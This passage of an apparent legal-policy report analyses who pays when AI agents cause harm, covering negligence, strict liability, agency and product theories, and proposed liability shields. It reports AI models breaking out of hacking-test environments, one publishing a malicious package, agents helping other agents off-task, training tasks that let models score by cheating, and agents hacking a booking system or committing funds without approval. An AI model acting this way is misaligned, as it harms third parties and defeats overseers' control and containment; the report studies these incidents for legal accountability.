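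The words "person or entity" may matter more. An AI system is presumably neither, so a jury could not assign 40% of the fault to the agent and leave the victim to bear that share. Meta could still try to shift some of the blame to Irregular. The Act creates no new right to sue, so a victim still needs an older ground for holding a company liable.

### Negligence in testing

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks victims will mostly have to prove negligence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, he says courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. A plaintiff would then have to show that the company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system. Carelessness is harder to prove while the industry has few settled safety practices, though Calo expects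 negligence law to encourage better ones, as it has in computer security.

For the break-ins, the companies have supplied some of the evidence themselves. Anthropic wrote that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had generally reviewed only a sample of the records from such tests, and only afterwards. It now asks outside testers to do several things before and during a test:

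- check before each test that the environment is sealed;
- confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task may look elsewhere for an answer;
- tell the model exactly which targets and actions are allowed;
- monitor the model in real time and end the exercise if it goes beyond those limits.

The SEC faulted Knight Capital in 2013 for having no instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning program. In a letter, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised similar questions about Meta, asking whether the company's containment and monitoring were adequate and who may approve a test with weaker safeguards.

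Because Anthropic wrote its new rules after the harm, a victim generally can't use them as proof of earlier fault. Anthropic's description of its old methods may be more useful, because courts often admit what a company's own investigation found about the causes. The new rules will matter more in the next case, as a measure of what a careful company does. A plaintiff may not need to explain how the model works internally. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone.

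Blaming Irregular would probably reduce a developer's share of the loss without removing it. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. If so, both sides are open to criticism. A customer usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but courts can make an exception when the work is inherently dangerous. Running a hacking model with reduced safeguards seems likely enough to meet that description.

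The biggest obstacle for many victims would be the usual limits on suing for purely financial loss, because a hacked company's main costs are often staff time and lost business.

### Tigers, dogs and dynamite

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested to Tucker that an AI company is a little like a tiger owner who did not lock the cage. He was describing negligence, since he blamed the owner for leaving the cage unlocked. But the law usually holds a tiger's owner liable for a mauling even if the cage was securely locked.

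The traditional rule for dogs is milder, although many states have replaced it by statute. The owner becomes strictly liable only after learning that the dog is unusually dangerous. That rule would suit AI models fairly well, because developers test each model and often publish the results. Anthropic has reported that Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package, took severely harmful actions in about 80% of simulated replays, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A company that kept running such a model without safeguards would be in a similar position to an owner who knows their dog is dangerous.

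Strict liability also applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Courts ask whether the activity is uncommon and whether it remains very risky even when people do it carefully. Some also weigh its value to the community, which is where Calo's doubt applies. Using an AI agent to book hotels would almost certainly not qualify. Hacking tests on models with reduced safeguards are a better candidate, but the incidents are mixed evidence. Anthropic thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended, which suggests that ordinary care would have been enough. OpenAI's models escaped from an environment the company had described as highly isolated, so a victim could argue that the danger remained despite the precautions.

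Gabriel Weil, another law professor, is a prominent advocate of strict liability for AI. The general case for it is strongest where nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliable. Under negligence law, a victim has to identify a precaution the company should have taken. If no such precaution exists, the victim bears the loss and the company has little financial reason to invent one. Strict liability would make the company pay anyway, which might also persuade it to run fewer dangerous tests. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) cites David Vladeck's argument that advanced AI fits the usual rules about principals and their agents so badly that strict liability may be the only stable solution.

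These are arguments for changing the law more than descriptions of it. The rules on animals and dangerous activities deal with physical harm, so a court willing to extend them to AI might still refuse to do so for lost money.

### Treating the agent like an employee

No American court appears to have applied *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs at work, to an AI agent. Applying it would be difficult because the employer's liability normally depends on a wrong by the employee, and some wrongs require intent. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as agents without intentions. If they are right, a court would have to judge the agent's conduct by an outside standard, such as what a careful human assistant would have done.

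Yao tries to adapt the older rules by looking at how the person and the agent divided the planning. His method sorts the particular step that did the harm, using the record of the interaction. A court would ask four things:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful one?
- Did the harmful step fall within the permissions the agent had?
- Did the agent do something irreversible, legally significant or risky to others without asking first?

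Yao's main example comes from a *New York Times* story of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. The sponsorship served the goal he had set, but he had not approved it. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor, lets the contractor choose the methods, and is usually not liable for them. The developer or deployer might then have to pay for failing to cap spending or require confirmation. A user who knowingly gave the agent full authority to sign contracts would share the blame.

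If the agent drops the user's goal and pursues one of its own, Yao applies the rule that an employer is not liable for an employee "on a frolic". He then adds his own proposal, that the loss be transferred to the developer under strict product liability. In an ordinary frolic the employee is left to pay, but an AI agent has no money.

Most of the 2026 break-ins were not frolics by Yao's test. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had pursued any goal beyond the exercises they had been given. OpenAI's case is more mixed, because some of its agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were helping other agents. The distinction hardly affects who pays for these incidents, since the developer was also the user, but it would matter a great deal for an agent sold to someone else.

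The weakness of this approach is that it depends on a record the developer or deployer usually controls. Yao therefore argues that courts should treat missing or selective logs as evidence against whoever was responsible for keeping them. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested his framework against court decisions.

### A badly trained agent as a defective product

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) thinks lawyers exaggerate how unusual AI is. He argues that AI agents mostly resemble other products and that tort law needs targeted changes, mainly for very complex systems and for those whose benefits go largely to other people. He compares the difficulty of proving causation to that in medical malpractice cases, where a patient might have stayed ill even with good treatment.

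Herbosch's most useful suggestion is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, a flaw that makes a product worse than its design. If a car's brakes fail because of a bad batch of steel, the maker is liable however careful it was, and the victim does not have to show that a safer design was feasible.

Anthropic's research gives this idea some support. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the practice tasks it was using in training, for problems such as letting a model score well by cheating. In a later experiment, it trained a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks, and that model was much more likely to do harm in simulated tests. But Anthropic could not trace the Mythos 5 incident to a single cause, so proving that bad tasks caused a particular break-in would still be hard.

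Product liability fits the Hugging Face incident poorly because strict product liability applies to products that a company sells or otherwise distributes commercially. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

### A purchasing agent and a $2 million loss

The same problem can arise after a company has released an agent. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

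Suppose a hotel manager tells an AI purchasing agent to buy 300 kilograms of salmon for no more than $9,000. The hotel is the user. The deployer is a catering service that offers the agent to hotels and runs it on its own computers. The developer wrote the agent and sold it to the catering service. The agent can ask for human approval before any risky action, but the developer left that feature off by default and the catering service never turned it on. The manager had noticed that the agent never asked for approval.

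The agent cannot find salmon at that price. It enters a fish supplier's computer system without permission and rearranges the deliveries to free some stock. A refrigerated lorry sits unattended over a weekend, and $2 million of seafood spoils. The supplier sues all three in California, where AB 316 stops each of them from arguing that the agent caused the harm on its own. The table assumes that the supplier's claim succeeds under each legal theory.

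| Legal route | Developer | Deployer (catering service) | User (hotel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if a jury divides the fault 50%, 40% and 10% | $1 million | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | $0 | $2 million | $0 |
| Employer-style liability, with the hotel as employer | $0 | $0 | $2 million |
| Yao's framework | $2 million, shared with the deployer | $2 million, shared with the developer | $0 |
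| Product defect | $2 million, shared with the deployer | $2 million, shared with the developer | $0 |

Negligence is the most likely of these to succeed. The amounts in that row are what each defendant would pay in the end, but in California the victim can collect all of a financial loss, such as spoiled stock, from any negligent defendant. The supplier could therefore collect the full $2 million from the catering service, which would then have to recover $1.2 million from the other two. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the catering service and the hotel would have to cover its $1 million.

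The dangerous-activity claim would probably fail, because buying fish is not dangerous in the way blasting is. If a court accepted it, the catering service would pay because it was running the agent. Employer-style liability is harshest on the hotel. The agent entered the supplier's system to do the job it had been given, so a court would probably treat the entry as part of its work, as it might for an overeager clerk. Yao would spare the hotel because its manager chose the goal but not the method. But the manager knew that the agent acted without approval, so even under his approach the hotel might have to pay something.

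The product liability claim depends on a court accepting that the agent is a product. If the court does, both companies in the chain of sale can be liable for the missing approval step, but the hotel is not liable under this claim because it didn't sell the agent. The EU's new Product Liability Directive would not help this supplier, because it does not cover damage to property used only for business.

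The result is different if the agent orders far too much salmon rather than breaking into anything. The hotel might lose $2 million on fish it cannot use, but the supplier has done nothing wrong and can probably hold the hotel to the contract. The hotel's best claim would be against the catering service, under their agreement. If that agreement limits compensation to a year's fees of $60,000, the hotel bears the other $1.94 million.

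The agent may also hand part of the job to an agent built by another company. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, says that no person chooses this combination of agents and that the handover often leaves no usable record. She notes that AB 316 does not specify which of the companies loses the autonomy defence. Under the text, all of them seem to lose it, since each developed or used a system that allegedly caused the harm. But they can still blame one another, and the fish supplier might not be able to prove which company's agent rearranged the deliveries. Srinivasan would require a log of every handover between agents and an identity for each agent that can be traced to its developer. She also suggests that legislators could presume the developer of the coordinating agent primarily responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

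## Should the law shield AI developers from liability for misuse?

Srinivasan's presumption about coordinating agents would make one developer easier to sue. American legislators have proposed broader changes since 2025. Some proposals would write a version of the tool defence into statute, so that a developer would not have to win the argument in court, and others would remove much of the defence. None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026.

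### The White House clause

On 20 March 2026 the Trump administration sent Congress the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a short list of recommendations. One is that states should not be allowed to penalize AI developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The framework is not draft legislation, so the recommendation's effect would depend on how Congress worded the law.

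It is unclear how much the word "penalize" covers in the White House framework's clause on misuse of AI. The clause plainly bars a state from fining an AI company each time a swindler uses its program to imitate somebody's voice. It might not bar a jury from awarding damages to the swindler's victim if the company was negligent, because the framework would let states go on enforcing "laws of general applicability" against developers, and negligence law applies to everyone. But in cases about medical devices, the Supreme Court has treated damages under state tort law as a form of state regulation, and a developer would argue that paying for someone else's crime is a penalty. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, think the clause could lead to a significant shield like those for gun makers and social media platforms.

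Even on the broad reading, the clause does not cover many of the current disputes. Suicide is not a crime, so the clause would not obviously affect the Raine family's suit. The break-ins of 2026 involved no third party who broke the law. Cooper and colleagues note that the framework barely addresses AI agents that act with limited human control.

The suits over the Florida State and Tumbler Ridge shootings are the most likely to be affected. The victims would answer that they are suing over OpenAI's own design choices and decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* points out that the framework already accepts some design duties, since it asks Congress to require age checks on AI services that children are likely to use. Judges have disagreed before about the distinction between a company's own design and a third party's misuse. California's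 highest court thought it made no difference in *Merrill*, while the Ninth Circuit relied on a similar one in *Lemmon*.

Congress has not adopted the March clause, and recent bills take the opposite approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals on advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. The administration may not want a broad shield either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he opposes a "liability exemption", which fits the narrow reading of the clause better than the broad one.

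### A shield for catastrophes in Illinois

The most far-reaching proposal came from a state. Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in the Illinois Senate in February 2026. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the text of the bill, would have protected the developer of a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. The protection covered "critical harms". To count as one, an event had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or do at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. The model also had to cause or materially enable the harm in one of two ways:

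- someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime if a human did it.

The second route goes well beyond the tool defence because it doesn't require a human wrongdoer. If an AI agent had broken into a power company's systems and done $1 billion of damage, the developer could have escaped liability because nobody had told the agent to do it. California's AB 316, by contrast, bars a developer from arguing in its defence that its system acted autonomously.

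Oddly, the thresholds also mean that a developer whose carelessness helped a poisoner kill 99 people would face ordinary negligence law, but could claim the shield if the poisoner killed 100.

In return, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model. The protocol had to summarise how the developer tested for these dangers, what results would worry it and what it might do about them. On release, the developer also had to publish a transparency report on the test results. It could redact trade secrets from both documents, and needed neither for a model that it did not expect to differ materially in capabilities or risk from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could instead sign up to the EU's safety requirements or let a federal agency test its models. The shield covered negligence, which is what most victims would be able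 to prove, but not harm that the developer caused intentionally or recklessly.

OpenAI supported the bill in April. Anthropic opposed it, and one of its officials called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", as Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports. OpenAI changed its position in May. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards national standards and had been silent on the safe harbour, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

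That explanation is hard to accept in full. The bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI", and developers would have had to publish the documents only to qualify for the shield. Without the shield, the bill would have required almost nothing. But OpenAI then endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315, which Anthropic also supported.

The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and the bill appears to have gone no further. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. That law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). From 2028, they must also pay for annual outside audits. The law gives victims no new right to sue, as McDermott's *Illinois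 advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes.

### A doctor, a patient and the RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower immunity in June 2025. U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would protect a developer from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. It mainly concerns ordinary mistakes rather than misuse. If a doctor used an AI program to check a dose, and the program approved ten times the right amount, a patient who suffered kidney damage as a result could sue the doctor but not the developer.

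To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, tests and limits, and a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape the product's answers. It could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would also have to warn professionals about known failures, and update the documents and warnings within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new flaw. It would lose immunity over a late update only if the delay led to the harm. Recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud and knowing misrepresentation would remain grounds for a suit.

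Senator Cynthia Lummis says in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the RISE Act "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI", and the Act's conditions on immunity support this. The immunity also has a precedent in drug law, where a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor. But that rule covers only warnings, whereas the RISE Act would also bar claims of defective design. It could also leave a patient without compensation, because a doctor who reasonably relied on the program would not be negligent, and the developer would be immune even if it had been negligent.

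PolicySoup's summary, *S. 2081 (119th)*, lists the bill as still in committee. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### How these compare with the gun and internet immunities

| Measure | What it covers | What the industry must do in return | What survives | Did ordinary law already protect the industry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 gun Act | Suits over criminal or unlawful misuse of guns | Nothing | Some defect claims, negligent entrustment by sellers, knowing breach of a gun-sales statute | Mostly; makers were winning |
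| Section 230 | Claims that treat a service as the publisher of other people's content | Nothing | Claims over its own content, intellectual property claims, federal prosecutions | Unclear; CompuServe won and Prodigy lost |
| White House clause | State penalties for a third party's unlawful conduct | Nothing stated | Generally applicable state laws | Partly; *Taamneh* and *Cox* help, but negligence and design claims are undecided |
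| Illinois SB 3444 | Mass casualties or $1 billion of property damage | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report | Intentional or reckless harm, and anything below the thresholds | Untested |
| RISE Act | AI errors in a licensed professional's work | Publish and update a model card, specification and warnings | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, non-professional use | Partly; the professional may take most of the blame |

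Unlike the two older immunities, SB 3444 and the RISE Act attach conditions to protection, mainly disclosure. Under SB 3444, a developer could have run weak tests, described them accurately and kept its protection, although releasing a model after publishing alarming results might have counted as reckless. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Munis that this was "a very weak requirement" in exchange for near-total protection.

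The effect of a liability shield depends on its exceptions and scope as well as its general rule. Under the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, New York and other states could restore some liability by passing statutes that fit the predicate exception. The White House clause would hinder similar efforts because it is aimed at the states. SB 3444 would have affected only claims under Illinois law, so it would not have applied to a family suing under California law.

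The biggest difference is in the last column. By the time Congress protected the gun industry, courts had heard claims against it for two decades and rejected most of them. Congress passed Section 230 because a court had punished Prodigy for moderating its message boards. AI developers have neither a long run of court victories nor a comparable ruling against them. Judges have only begun to decide whether a chatbot is a product and whether its maker has a duty to warn anyone, and a shield passed now would keep them from answering many of those questions.

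### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Hawley asked why parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car but not the maker of a harmful AI product (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley introduce bill allowing victims to sue AI companies*). U.S. Congress' *S. 2937* (2025), the text of the bill, treats every AI system as a product and lets individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. A developer would be liable if the claimant proved any of these:

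- it did not take reasonable care over the design;
- it did not take reasonable care over instructions and warnings;
- the product did not match a specific promise the developer had made about it;
- the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

The last is strict liability. A claimant who challenged the design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A court could infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind usually result from defects.

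The bill would weaken several arguments in the tool defence. Developers could not argue that their software was not a product, or that foreseeable misuse excused a defect in it. Terms of use that unreasonably limited liability would be unenforceable. But the claimant would still have to prove proximate cause, so OpenAI could still argue that a murderer's choice was too remote from anything it did.

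The bill would treat deployers more leniently. A deployer that substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it would be liable as if it were the developer. Otherwise, a court would have to drop the deployer from the case, provided the developer was before the court and able to pay. In the spoiled seafood example, the fish supplier's federal claim would therefore fall on the agent's developer if the catering service had used the agent as intended. The supplier might still sue the catering service for negligence under state law, which the bill leaves mostly unchanged.

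The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred before then. Developers can fairly object that they cannot redesign a product retroactively. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as introduced, with no later stage. It too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

The SAFE AI Act deals more directly with AI agents. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. These third parties are the victims, whereas the third party in the White House clause is the wrongdoer.

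Such a rule would help victims like Hugging Face, and it would help them much more if they did not also have to prove carelessness. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors may change the wording before they introduce it in Congress.

Other politicians have suggested general duties of care. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)). In September, senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). A House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans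 To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### Arguments for a shield

A liability shield changes the result only where a judge or jury would otherwise have found the developer at fault. Supporters can point out that a developer may be remote from a crime, as when a student uses a general-purpose model for two years to revise chemistry and then uses what he learned to poison someone. Hardly anyone would blame the developer in that case, but ordinary law already deals with it through proximate cause and the limits on duty.

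A liability shield would also reduce the cost of defeating weak claims. Without one, a company may spend years and millions of dollars fighting such a claim, or settle to avoid the expense, as the gun industry complained before 2005. Small developers would be hurt most. An early ruling on duty, or a rule making the loser of a hopeless suit pay the costs, would address this problem more precisely than immunity. Neither would remove the uncertainty that, according to the RISE Act's findings, is slowing the use of AI in the professions.

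The White House mainly argues that developers need one national rule. It calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and a company can't easily train a separate model for each state. That is a good reason for uniform technical standards but a weaker one for immunity, because car makers sell the same cars nationwide under the tort law of fifty states. A national rule could also favour victims, as the EU's new directive does.

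The case for shielding developers of open models is more persuasive. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't monitor how people use it, cut off a user or take it back. A criminal may remove its safeguards in an afternoon. If developers could be sued for every such misuse, universities and small companies might stop publishing models, and researchers would lose the chance to examine them. But a developer knows before release that people will remove the safeguards, so publishing a very dangerous model could itself be careless.

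None of the three shields fits this problem well. SB 3444 would have protected only models above very high computing thresholds, which excludes nearly all small developers. The RISE Act concerns professionals, and the White House clause would protect the largest companies as fully as a student. Two other approaches are closer to what open developers need. The EU exempts free software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity, and the AI LEAD Act would not hold a developer strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification.

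Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees the White House framework as a "try-first" approach to AI, according to Reason's *Trump just released a framework to govern AI* (2026). There are good reasons to let people try a technology before regulators approve it, but the usual safeguard is that someone can sue if it goes wrong, and a liability shield removes some of that protection.

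### Arguments against a shield

Liability gives a developer a financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose a monitoring system costs $3 million a year and would prevent a 1% annual chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so a developer that must pay for its accidents should buy the system. A developer with immunity would do better financially to skip the system and save $3 million a year, unless it worried about its reputation or a regulator.

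This argument is weaker when the developer can't pay for all the harm. If it owns only $200 million, that is the most it can lose, so its expected loss is $2 million a year and it has no financial reason to spend $3 million, even under full liability. Liability alone is therefore a poor way to prevent catastrophes, and someone could reasonably propose replacing it with strong safety rules. SB 3444 did not contain such rules, and it required victims to prove intent or recklessness. The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities usually doesn't depend on the company's state of mind.

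A shield also leaves injured people to bear the loss. The person who misused the model is often dead, in prison or penniless, so the developer may be the only one able to pay. Congress has sometimes limited an industry's liability while providing compensation for the people it harmed. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident, but requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a common pool. Under a programme that began in 1988, people injured by childhood vaccines claim first from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. Neither SB 3444 nor the RISE Act includes insurance or a fund, and the White House framework does not suggest one.

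Earlier immunity laws have largely shifted litigation to disputes over what they cover. Lawyers have argued for two decades about which statutes are "applicable" to gun sales, and the Supreme Court has still not settled the question. Courts read Section 230 broadly in *Zeran*, a year after Congress passed it, and plaintiffs needed more than twenty years to establish that some design claims fall outside it. Section 230's defenders can fairly reply that many websites could not have hosted the public's posts without it.

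Legislatures can correct a mistake, as California did when it repealed its gun immunity a year after *Merrill*. Congress has been slower to revise Section 230, which it wrote in the age of message boards, and judges are now deciding whether it covers advertisements that Meta's software helps to write. An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider an AI liability shield after a few years. The RISE Act has no expiry date, and SB 3444 would have lapsed only if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.
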